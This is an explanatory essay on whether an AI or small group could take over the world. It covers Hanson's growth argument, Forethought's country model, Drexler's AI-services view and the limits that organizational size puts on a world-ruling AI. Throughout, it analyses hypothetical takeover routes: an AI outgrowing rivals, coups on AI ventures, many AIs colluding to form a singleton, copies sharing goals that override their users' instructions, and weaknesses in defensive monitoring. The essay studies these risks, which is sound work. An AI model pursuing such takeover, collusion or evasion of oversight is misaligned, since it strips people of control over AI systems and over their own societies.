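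The evidence since 1999 is mixed for Hanson's view. In the original essay, Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for human in conversation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that most of the value in tools comes from specific ones, and that the same should be true of intelligence. Single language models now pass for human and also write code and prove theorems, so one technology can be broader than Hanson expected. But the companies that make these models depend on a worldwide chip industry, and they have not kept their methods secret for long.

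Many people who worry about AI have also given up the idea that a small team could outgrow the world. *Foom and doom 1*, an essay that defends a version of this idea, reports that most AI safety researchers consider it between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". They are less dismissive of rapid progress in general. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarized a debate about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the more skeptical of the two researchers, put the chance at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Both estimates are far above Hanson's one percent, but they concern a different question, because many developers could go through such an explosion together.

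### How long a secret has to last

The effect of spreading can be worked out with a simple example. Suppose a group has a share s of world output and doubles it every d years, while everyone else doubles theirs every D years. At the start the others are (1 − s)/s times as large as the group, which makes up 1/d − 1/D doublings on them each year. It therefore equals them after

t = log₂((1 − s)/s) ÷ (1/d − 1/D) years.

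To match the output of the rest of the world, a group with 0.1 percent of world output has to grow by a factor of 999 relative to the rest, or just under ten doublings. If its output doubles every year while the rest of the world's doubles every 15 years, it catches up in about 10.7 years. If its output doubles every month, it catches up in about 10 months. But if its methods spread so well that the rest of the world's output doubles every 1.2 years, a group that doubles its output every year needs about 60 years to catch up. Its output would have to grow by a factor of about a billion billion in that time, and physical limits would almost certainly stop everyone's growth long before then, while the group was still behind.

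The group's initial size makes much less difference than its growth rate. If the group doubles its output every year while the world economy takes the usual 15 years, starting at a tenth of the size adds only about three and a half years. Hanson's point that any one venture is tiny compared with the world is therefore weaker than the point about keeping a powerful method secret. If others adopt the whole method after a delay and then grow just as fast, the group's share stops rising, so the group must keep its secret for as long as the times given above. A group that starts at 0.1 percent of world output, doubles yearly and loses its secret after two years will have reached less than 0.4 percent. With monthly doublings, ten months of secrecy would be enough to reach about half of world output.

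Whether anything in the physical economy could double that fast is also in dispute. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote an Anthropic researcher who tells people to expect whole economies to double in the 2030s. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Even at 10 percent a year, the group in the example would need about 140 years. But Moll and Imas are forecasting national economies, and a company can grow much faster than its country for as long as others can supply what it needs. Their forecast is therefore better evidence against a country soon taking over through growth than against one company rising rapidly from a small base.

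### Could a country do it?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is the fullest attempt to answer Hanson in economic terms, though it starts with a country, which is already far larger than any research group. This tentative analysis by Tom Davidson examines whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without military action. Davidson assumes that AI eventually automates both mental and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more labor, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

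When every economy grows at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. Rising growth rates would change them. Forethought uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. In this equation the growth rate is proportional to output, so larger countries grow faster. If a country with an output of 1 starts at 3 percent a year, one with an output of 1.5 starts at 4.5 percent. After twenty years the first has reached 2.5 and the second 15. Two years later the equation gives the second country infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

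The same effect appears if both countries follow the same growth curve, with one further along it. At 3 percent growth, a country 50 percent larger than its competitor is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point with a toy function, E(t) = e^(tⁿ), with n greater than 1. If n is 2, a group that is L years ahead leads by a factor of e^(2Lt + L²), which grows without limit over time. But the lead stays at L years only if the follower never speeds up by copying, an assumption Hanson rejects.

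Forethought adds trade to the model and finds that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, and if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It might get past half by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent to 8 between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from a quarter to a little over 70 percent. This comparison is weak, because Britain took four centuries and never came near half. A coalition is a more plausible leader, since the United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

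No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips are the clearest case. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, has learned over many years. Forethought imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep its lead because the others would shrink too, and it could avoid the shock by separating gradually. An economy that doubles every year would also recover from a threefold fall in about 19 months. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would choose autarky, provided that growth becomes that fast.

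Davidson found the spread of technology much harder to answer. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. Forethought therefore expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States, even if American AI directs it. It concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The United States and its allies, or a small group that had seized power, might make that effort by extending existing controls on chip exports.

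Members of a coalition also have a reason not to begin, because some of them could later turn on the rest. If 51 people out of 100 join together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought replies that one country's government can stop its own people from splitting off. Space might make a temporary lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that held 90 percent of world output for a while could claim most of the rest of that energy before others caught up.

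Davidson also considered a single company that has the only frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To outgrow the rest of the world in the nine months before a competitor catches up, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought originally estimated a doubling time of about a year at that stage, which would be too slow. Davidson later decided that the calculation should start with the much better AI that exists after a burst of software progress. That made success more plausible, but Davidson would still bet against it.

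### Does copying speed up too?

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, argued that Davidson had overestimated the spread of technology. Kokotajlo's reasoning was that ideas spread at a human pace. If one country's AI made progress a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart its products and learn to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that he saw no reason why it should speed up invention more than copying.

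*Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) models competition between a leading and a following country, which helps show what they disagree about. The follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month by learning from the leader. In a simpler version, where the leader's own research gains v units a month and the follower's gains r, the gap settles at (v − r)/δ. If v − r is 1 unit a month and δ is 10 percent, the gap settles at 10 units. If AI makes research in both countries a hundred times faster but leaves δ unchanged, as Kokotajlo expects, the gap settles at 1,000 units. If copying also becomes a hundred times faster, the gap stays at 10.

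A follower can copy faster only if it has good AI of its own or can buy it from the leader. Davidson accepted that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead, if anyone had one, could be worth a thousand times as many researchers, who would also be much smarter and think four times as fast. A country using AI six months behind the frontier might then copy too slowly. But the software explosion would eventually run out, and others would catch up in AI. They could still compete if factories and robots took years longer to multiply. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the software explosion, so that the leader would already have more than half of the useful capital by the time others caught up.

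They also disagreed about how much bargaining power existing companies would have. Davidson thought that ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any machines it built with the leader's AI, or wait six months and work with a competitor. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hire away ASML's staff, buy from its suppliers, steal its data or buy the company. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because much of the knowledge is in people's heads and on machines with no internet connection, and thought that going to the suppliers would delay the leader by many months while it learned to build the machines itself. Davidson guessed that Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might sabotage every other project for years, so that ASML would have nobody else to wait for. In that case, the leader would be stopping its rivals by force and using the time to outgrow them.

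### Takeover without outgrowing anyone

If Hanson is right, a small AI project can't outgrow everyone else. His objection is therefore about domination, though people often confuse it with Hayek's argument that nobody can plan an economy, since both appeal to the economy's complexity. An AI that knew everything about every factory in the world would have solved Hayek's problem, but it would still face Hanson's if it owned no factories and couldn't build any. An AI that owned nearly all the factories but had no idea what people wanted would have solved Hanson's problem and still face Hayek's.

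A country might also outgrow the rest of the world and still be unable to stop its rivals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this point to Davidson, who posted the exchange under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can dominate neither country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable those weapons. North Korea's position also shows that a very small economy can deter a very large one, although deterring an enemy is much easier than disarming it.

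A small group can also gain power by taking control of what other people built. Officers who stage a coup take over an army and a state without first outgrowing their country's economy. An AI that already ran much of the economy for its human owners wouldn't need to outgrow it either. In *AI risk again*, Hanson accepts that some future AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, and expects humanity to do fine as long as each venture is a small part of the world. This depends on the coups staying separate, and Hanson doubts that many AIs would act together.

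Hanson's account of interdependence also suggests how a small group could hold back its rivals. If nobody can make advanced chips without suppliers in many countries, a small group will struggle to build its own industry, but so will its rivals. A group that controlled one input they all needed could stop them without producing much else.

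## The objection that advanced AI will be many services and not one agent

In Hayek's and Hanson's arguments, an agent may want to rule but would face obstacles. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone would need to build such an agent. Much of the report responds to the book by Bostrom, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which advanced AI consists of many systems that each perform some task, such as translating a text or designing an engine. Agents also exist, but as products that people order for a purpose, and progress doesn't depend on them.

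Drexler makes two independent claims. The first is that AI services can together do anything a general agent could do, so nobody needs the agent. The second is that if somebody builds a hostile agent anyway, it will face defenders who already have comparable AI and have prepared for it.

### General intelligence without a general agent

AI research is a collection of tasks, such as preparing data, proposing designs for a network and testing the results. Drexler expects AI to take over more and more of these tasks, so that AI technology improves faster and faster without any one system rewriting itself. One of the services would be developing new services. Drexler had earlier changed his ideas about nanotechnology in a similar way. He first imagined machines that copy themselves, but later came to prefer factories in which no single machine can copy itself.

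Drexler also suggests how a collection of narrow systems could look like one broad system to its users. Software would give every task and service a position in a space with many dimensions, with similar ones close together, and send each task to the nearest service. If none was close, it would send the task to a slower, broader service that could train a new one. The online retailer Alibaba already matches customers to products this way, choosing from billions of items.

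The argument for specialization is old. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and salespeople, and it would gain little by having one person do all their jobs. Drexler found the same pattern in a 2017 translation system, which contained thousands of small networks and a component that sent each sentence fragment to a few of them. During training, the small networks came to specialize in particular aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them these specialties.

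Some people expected a group of advanced AIs to behave like a single agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some quantity, called its utility. Drexler points out that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, as does one that acts only once and so can't contradict itself. A system can therefore meet them without having plans for the world.

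A group of consistent agents can also be inconsistent as a group. Suppose three AIs vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can describe the group's preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Drexler argues that services can supply what people want from AI, such as self-driving cars, spacecraft designs and patient care. Customers can test a service separately, replace it if it fails, or pay a competing service to criticize its work. A general agent would need the same abilities, but they would be hidden inside one system that is harder to check.

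Other writers have since argued that specialized AI systems will do better than general ones. According to *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), no single model can be the best at every task, and relying on one is like asking a general practitioner to perform brain surgery. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that even human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way, and that an AI can be extremely useful without being general. But a ruler doesn't have to be the best at every task, because it can use specialized systems, much as a hospital director relies on surgeons.

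The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that deep discoveries will come from diverse teams of AIs. One member of a team may solve a problem that another can't, and a diverse team is slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived because a few researchers kept working on it. A team can also have some cautious members and others who try long shots, while one researcher would find it hard to do both. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI teams to get these benefits more easily than human teams, because disagreement between models doesn't cause resentment.

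Singer and Garzino Demo would not count the translation system's small networks as a diverse team, because networks that learn together toward one objective share blind spots. They want members that differ in their training data or even in their basic design. But one agent can still direct such a team. In one arrangement they propose, a "principal investigator" agent divides up a goal, gives the parts to specialized agents and combines the results. An AI ruler could run its laboratories this way. If it used only copies of itself, it might discover less than a more varied world would, but that would threaten its position only if a competitor were free to use the discoveries it missed.

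### The pull toward agents

In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander summarized Drexler's idea as a future in which AI looks a lot like current AI, but better. One of Alexander's examples was a service that could run a presidential campaign but couldn't design a rocket, just as Photoshop can't run a spreadsheet. He found the idea close to common sense but had three doubts about it.

Some tasks, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from. People handle these with common sense, which comes from knowing something about thousands of other subjects. Drexler agrees that such tasks may need systems with broad knowledge that can learn as they go, but believes these could still be services. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to produce, since developers might train an AI in a simulated world, a process rather like the evolution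 that gave humans their drives. Finally, thinking well involves choosing what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to try first, and a system that can't make such choices might fall behind one that can. Alexander expected pressure to build agents if they get better results, and could not see why Drexler disagreed.

A service might also become an agent by accident. One commenter on the review thought this would happen first to trading programs, which keep learning from a market that their own trades affect. A doctoral student working on the problem replied that such feedback doesn't automatically give a system the goal of influencing the world, and that developers can build systems that optimize only for immediate results. The student still thought agents might emerge unintentionally.

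In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) described economic pressure against building single-minded agents. She noted that employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and customers might prefer AI of the same kind. An AI that tries to make Walmart profitable could forecast sales and plan strategy without considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains, because it wasn't built to behave like that. If single-minded agents tend to cause expensive surprises, customers will favor something milder. But this would limit only what most customers buy, and one reckless buyer might be enough to cause trouble.

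AI has since become more general than the 2019 report led readers to expect. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* traces the difference to foundation models, which developers train once on a broad range of material and then adapt to many uses. After reading the report, its author had pictured a separate model for each task in the economy, trained from scratch. Today one model can plan a campaign, translate speeches and help design a rocket. Agents that run errands have also become mass-market products.

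By 2023 Drexler had accepted that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that a single system could contain very broad abilities. He added that general models also make specialization easier, since developers can adapt one to a task with some extra training or just instructions. Drexler's 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* interprets the new "agentic" systems as groups of specialists directed by another model, and treats "generalist" as one more specialized role.

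In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler calls intelligence a resource rather than an entity. He compares AI systems to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where some people made plans, others chose among them, others carried out limited tasks, and nobody understood the whole. A system that has to finish a job on time and within a budget has no reason to collect resources without limit.

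Many of today's agents fit this description, because they do a job and then stop. But this limit comes as much from their instructions as from the technology. A user who tells an agent to make as much money as possible, with no deadline or budget, has given it an open-ended goal. In 2019 Drexler accepted there was no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought advanced services would make general agents easier to build, and that somebody would probably build one unless others actively prevented it.

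### One owner, many services

Even if services can do everything that a general agent could, someone could still use them to stop every rival, because separate services can have the same owner. A company or government that controlled the best services for research, hacking, surveillance and weapons design could dominate everyone else and become a singleton, even if no part of the system had ambitions of its own.

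Drexler accepts that this kind of concentration could happen. AI research was spread over many independent groups when he wrote, and automation would allow that to continue. But if progress accelerates steeply and depends on proprietary tools, wide gaps could open between competing groups. One leader could end up with the strongest capabilities, though its research might still consist of separate services.

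Obedient services could even make a human ruler more secure. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or join a coup. A ruler with AI services would need fewer of them. Drexler's argument shows that an AI ruler isn't inevitable, but it doesn't rule one out. It also doesn't support the claim that the world would be too hard to administer, because services that can perform and coordinate any task would make an economy easier to run.

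### Prepared defenders

The defenders Drexler describes would be a more serious obstacle to domination. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might have "superpowers" in areas such as hacking, strategy and technology development. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if it is substantially better in that area than the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler distinguishes these from "supercapabilities", abilities that are enormous by present standards. An AI that could break into any of today's computers would have a hacking superpower now. If everybody had already used equally good AI to repair their software, the same AI would have only a supercapability and might not be able to break into any computer.

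Drexler proposes to prepare such a world in advance. AI systems would first compete to design attacks and defenses in simulations that deliberately favored the attackers but gave the defenders far more resources. Governments or other institutions would then build the defenses that won by a wide margin. They would watch physical activity closely enough to know the most that any untrustworthy party could do, and keep enough force ready to stop it. The plan does not depend on giving the hostile agent better goals.

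A hostile agent would also exist alongside other powerful AI systems. AI is software, so anyone who can build a powerful system can usually run many copies and train different versions. Drexler therefore finds it hard to imagine one system more capable than the rest of the world combined. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) similarly criticizes the AI 2027 scenario for letting the leading AI gain godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly the same.

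An example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a hostile agent has 10 units of strength and nine defenders have 8 units each, or 72 in total. If the agent's strength doubles every month while theirs stays the same, it has 80 units after three months and can defeat all nine combined. If theirs doubles every month too, it never catches up with their total.

The example assumes that one unit of defense can stop one unit of attack, but releasing an engineered virus might take much less effort than containing it. If stopping each unit of attack took ten units of defense, the defenders would need 100 units at the start, and they have only 72. Drexler's answer is to give the defense far more resources than the attack, and he thinks a civilization with advanced AI would have enough to do this. But it would have to commit those resources before the attack, perhaps while many people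 still doubted the danger.

The defenders may not need AI agents of their own. Grace argues that an AI agent should be compared with people who have the best available tools. For example, an AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who used the new image generators. Grace doesn't claim that people would stay ahead, but a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent by other means.

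Grace lists three advantages that an agent might keep over tools. Some abilities might not exist as tools. An agent can also keep its final goal in mind at every step, while a tool that does one part of a job has no information about the job's purpose. And it's easier to use your own mental abilities than a tool, so people who are good at mental arithmetic do more sums than people who have to find a calculator. This last advantage matters little for large decisions, since almost anyone will find a calculator before buying a house.

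Grace expects that agents might do substantially better than people with AI tools at quick interactions with people and in strategic situations that change rapidly, which would include many cyberattacks and coups. People with tools might do nearly as well at slow, important work such as advanced science. They could therefore help design defenses years ahead, as Drexler proposes, but might have to leave the fighting to automated systems.

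The defenders also have to be ready first. The argument in the part of Drexler's report titled "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability" covers only a well-prepared world. Elsewhere in the report, he accepts that AI could speed up AI research and open a large gap between the leader and the runner-up. Strong advantages in technology, strategy or hacking could then be decisive. A hostile agent or an ambitious government with such a lead before the defenses existed would not face the comparable opponents the argument relies on.

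Opponents with access to the same software would not be comparable in strength if one had far better chips. Even equally strong opponents would have a reason to attack if their AI advisers all reported that whoever struck first would win.

Drexler later answered, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that attacking would be a bad bet, because nobody can be confident of winning an AI race and advanced AI would give everyone much more to lose. Suppose a country with half the world's resources can share in a thousandfold expansion and end up with 500 times the world's present resources. If it instead tries to take 90 percent and wins, it will have 900 times. If it loses, assume it falls back to the half it has today.

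Drexler assumes that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. The country should then gamble only if its chance of losing is below

ln(900/500) ÷ ln(900/0.5) ≈ 0.08.

In other words, it would need to be at least 92 percent sure of victory. But if every extra unit were worth as much as the last, it would need to be only 56 percent sure. A government that already had far more than its people could use might see little value in gaining more, but an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would value every extra unit equally. Abundance is therefore a better reason to expect peace between governments than to expect a hostile AI to keep the peace.

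The defenses could also become a ruler. A security system that watches everyone and can stop any threat has most of the power that domination requires. Drexler doesn't want one AI to control the world, even with good intentions. He thinks nobody could define human values in a way that everyone accepted, and that powerful states would try to stop such an AI before it took over. He wants impartial security services that would let people live safely alongside AIs with different values. But if all these services answer to one authority that nobody can remove, the result is close to Bostrom's singleton. The world would have no ruler only if several independent parties controlled the defenses and each could resist the others.

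With that condition, Drexler's argument passes the test for an objection to domination. An agent that faced prepared opponents of comparable strength could not stop them all, however well it understood the economy. But the claim that advanced AI will be many services does not show whether those opponents would be close enough behind the leader.

### If the many make a deal

Several AIs of similar strength could also agree to act together. If all the powerful AIs set up a body that could enforce their agreements on everyone, including themselves, they would form a singleton in Bostrom's sense even though none of them had defeated the others.

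They could have good reasons to do so. Suppose two equally strong groups of AIs are competing for the same resources, and a war would destroy 40 percent of those resources. Each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 60 percent, so fighting would get it 30 percent on average. Both do better under any division that gives each more than 30 percent, if each can trust the other to respect it. An authority with the power to inspect and punish both sides would solve the problem of trust.

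Such a deal could make the whole group act more like one agent than Drexler's remarks on utility suggest. He was right that there is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities. But suppose the AIs find a deal that can't be improved for one of them without making another worse off, and that they can settle some questions by lottery. By a standard result in economics, their joint plan then maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that would reflect how well each had bargained. The three AIs whose votes on A, B and C formed a cycle could avoid it by signing a contract instead of voting.

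European history gives some reason to doubt that the AIs would all join. When one state grew too strong, the others usually allied against it, and for centuries this kept any of them from ruling the continent. The AIs might form opposing alliances too. States have often failed to agree because they could not check each other's intentions. AIs might be able to do this more easily, for example by inspecting each other's code, but that would help only if each could prove that it was running the code it had shown.

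Drexler has argued that AI services are unlikely to conspire. He notes that a system that only turns one text into another, by a fixed procedure, can't negotiate or adjust its behavior to suit a partner. Developers can also set up AIs as competitors and critics of one another, and limit what they can communicate. These are good reasons to expect that a well-designed set of services won't plot against its users. The argument is weaker for agents that remember past dealings and communicate freely, and it doesn't apply to an open agreement, in which governments or companies tell their AIs to negotiate.

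Having many AIs instead of one would give more parties a say in the deal, but people would benefit only if some of those parties represented them. A coalition of a hundred AIs that excluded humans could be as hard to remove as a single AI. But its members, like the countries in Forethought's coalition, might later turn on one another.

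## The objection that a world-sized agent would be slowed or split by its own size

An AI that ruled the whole world might split because its parts had different goals, as a coalition of AIs could. Human organizations tend to become slower and more wasteful as they grow, and empires have lost provinces to their governors. An AI that acted everywhere at once would need many parts, and keeping them informed and under control might take most of its effort.

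### Why organizations stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist. A car maker could in principle buy every weld separately from whichever welder offered the best price that morning. Coase answered that using a market has costs, such as finding people, haggling and writing contracts, and that a firm avoids many of them by giving orders. He thought that giving orders also costs more as a firm grows, so instead of one giant firm doing everything, each firm stops growing when organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

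Decisions in a large organization are delayed because they have to wait for messages. Information also gets lost, since each manager shortens the reports from the level below. And employees have their own aims. A department head may want a bigger budget, and a salesperson may keep quiet about a lost customer. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal, who wants something done, can't fully check on the agent who does it.

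If n parts of an organization all have to consult each other, they need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten people and about 500 billion for a million. A hierarchy where everyone reports to one superior needs only n − 1 links, or 999,999 for a million people, but messages have further to travel. If every manager has ten subordinates, an organization of about a million has six levels below the top, and a message between two people at the bottom may have to go up six levels and down six. If each of those twelve steps preserves 90 percent of what matters in the message, about 28 percent arrives.

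*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of AI agents, gives formulas for how much working time such links take. If each link takes a fraction c of an agent's time, an agent that talks to everyone in a group of n agents spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination. In a hierarchy, the average is 2c(n − 1)/n. If c is 1 percent, 101 agents who all talk to one another have no time left for work, while the average in a hierarchy stays below 2 percent however large it grows. Adding agents therefore doesn't bring a hierarchy to a halt, but it still has to cope with delay, lost information and disloyalty.

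### One AI or billions

A world-ruling AI would probably consist of many copies. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that even if developers trained only one AGI, they would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. Some copies might then run power stations while others watched laboratories on another continent, and each would know things the others didn't. The copies would start out identical, but one that had spent a year bargaining with generals might end up with different aims from one that had spent the year designing chips.

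In 2024 Robin Hanson debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, who published a commented transcript, *Robin Hanson AI x-risk debate highlights and analysis*. Shapira described an AI so much smarter than people that it could manipulate everybody on the internet at once. Hanson replied that this might work "if there was only one of them", but that there could be billions at similar levels, and that other people would use their own AIs to protect themselves. He compared this to the way competition restrains corporations, which are already far better at marketing than any customer is at resisting it.

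Hanson's argument was about AIs that work for different people, not about copies of one AI turning on each other. It is therefore closer to Drexler's argument about prepared defenders than to Coase's about the limits of a firm. Shapira imagined a single system that could copy itself a billion times and pass a discovery from one part to another in under a millisecond. That is too fast for a system spread over a planet, since light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth. The extra delay hardly matters, though, because it is still far shorter than the day a human memo takes.

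Both could be describing the same machines. Most people who use AI today talk to copies of a few models, and each copy works for whoever is using it. If a billion copies put their users' instructions first, they will often work against each other, as Hanson expects. But they could act together if they share a goal that overrides those instructions, and having many users would then offer little protection.

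### What shared values would remove

The best-known reply to the objection from size came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that large companies have many advantages, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees and eventually cancel out those advantages. Dai attributed most of these costs to differences in values. If all the workers were AIs loyal to one person, or copies of one AI, they could ask each other for information and get an honest answer. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of a single AI shouldn't control everything.

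One advantage of size on Dai's list is that monopolies in different industries can merge. Suppose one company is the only maker of small motors, which cost it $20 each, and another is the only maker of toy boats, which need one motor each and cost nothing else to make. At a price of P dollars, customers buy 100 − P boats. The motor company earns most by charging $60 for a motor. The boat company then earns most by charging $80 for a boat, and the two sell 20 boats and earn $1,200 between them. If they merge and the boat division gets its motors at cost, the most profitable price for a boat falls to $60, and they sell 40 boats and earn $1,600. Customers and owners both gain. But a merged human company is harder to manage, and the cost of managing it may use up the extra $400. A company of like-minded AIs could keep more of that money.

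Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found this compelling but pointed to difficulties that shared values would not remove. In Shah's experience, a large company's plan was too big and complicated for its employees to understand, even though they didn't necessarily want anything different from what the company wanted. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might take more effort than it saved, even if everyone were perfectly loyal.

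Dai answered with Hanson's idea that each division could work like a separate company, with a chief executive stepping in only on the rare occasions when coordination is worthwhile. Nobody would then need to understand the entire plan. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so it would be harder to tell which ones did their job badly. Dai suggested giving each division its own profit-and-loss account. Shah thought this a good point, but had been assuming that each division would become the only supplier in its field, so the firm could not replace it.

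By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt companies more than complexity does. Dai was still unsure, because Hanson had once said that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai had asked Hanson what other factors were involved but got no answer.

An experiment in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) supports Hanson's remark. It tested teams whose members all ran the same language model. In one kind of task, they had to collect resources, work through a chain of technologies, meet at one site and build something together at the same moment. Across all tasks, the teams earned only about 6 percent of the total score, and larger models were not reliably better. Identical models with a joint task had little reason to quarrel, so they must have lacked some of the skills needed to work together.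 Better training might supply these skills, and the result does not suggest a permanent limit.

### A company run by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how such an organization might work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. An AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would keep sending out specialized copies and absorbing what they learned. The copies would exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing messages, which Patel expects to eliminate nearly all miscommunication. If he is right, Shah's complicated plan would be much easier to share. Patel gave only 25 percent odds that the essay roughly describes how such firms will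 work.

Patel used Coase's theory to predict that firms would grow much larger, because AIs would make it cheaper to organize work internally. But he didn't think one firm would inevitably take over the entire economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argued that any internal plan needs an outside measure of success. A company gets this measure from its profits and losses, and without it, the company may become very good at meeting targets that no longer relate to what customers want.

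An AI that ruled the world would have no competitors to expose its mistakes. Most of the resulting damage would be economic, which a ruler can survive. But its defenses could also deteriorate, endangering the ruler itself, because a security force that never meets a serious opponent can't find out whether its methods work. The AI could hold exercises in which some of its copies play rebels, but those copies would tend to overlook whatever the defenders overlooked.

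*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. In some teams this number keeps growing as more agents join, and in others it reaches a ceiling. A standard formula from statistics shows how a ceiling can arise. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth only

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

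independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, ten agents are worth about 3.6, and a million are worth 5. A million copies might therefore agree that a laboratory is harmless and all be wrong for the same reason. Anyone who found a way to fool one copy could use it on all the others. The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate would in this case help a rival.

### Experiments on teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is one of the largest controlled comparisons of single agents and teams. It combined nine language models, five ways of organizing them and six sets of tasks, for 260 configurations after leaving out a few for a model that was no longer available. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each member of a larger team had less. Averaged over all the tasks, the results were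 as follows.

| Structure | How the agents work together | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Works alone | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Each works alone, and an aggregator joins the answers | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | All the agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator hands out the work and checks it | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, with some direct contact between the others | 45.2% | 44.3 |

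These averages combine very different results for different tasks. On financial analysis, a single agent solved 34.9 percent and a centralized team 63.1 percent. One agent on the team could follow the regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied the effects on operations. On planning tasks from Minecraft, a single agent did better, solving 56.8 percent against 28.2 percent for a centralized team. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which everyone could already see, before a third did the only necessary step. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent could already solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

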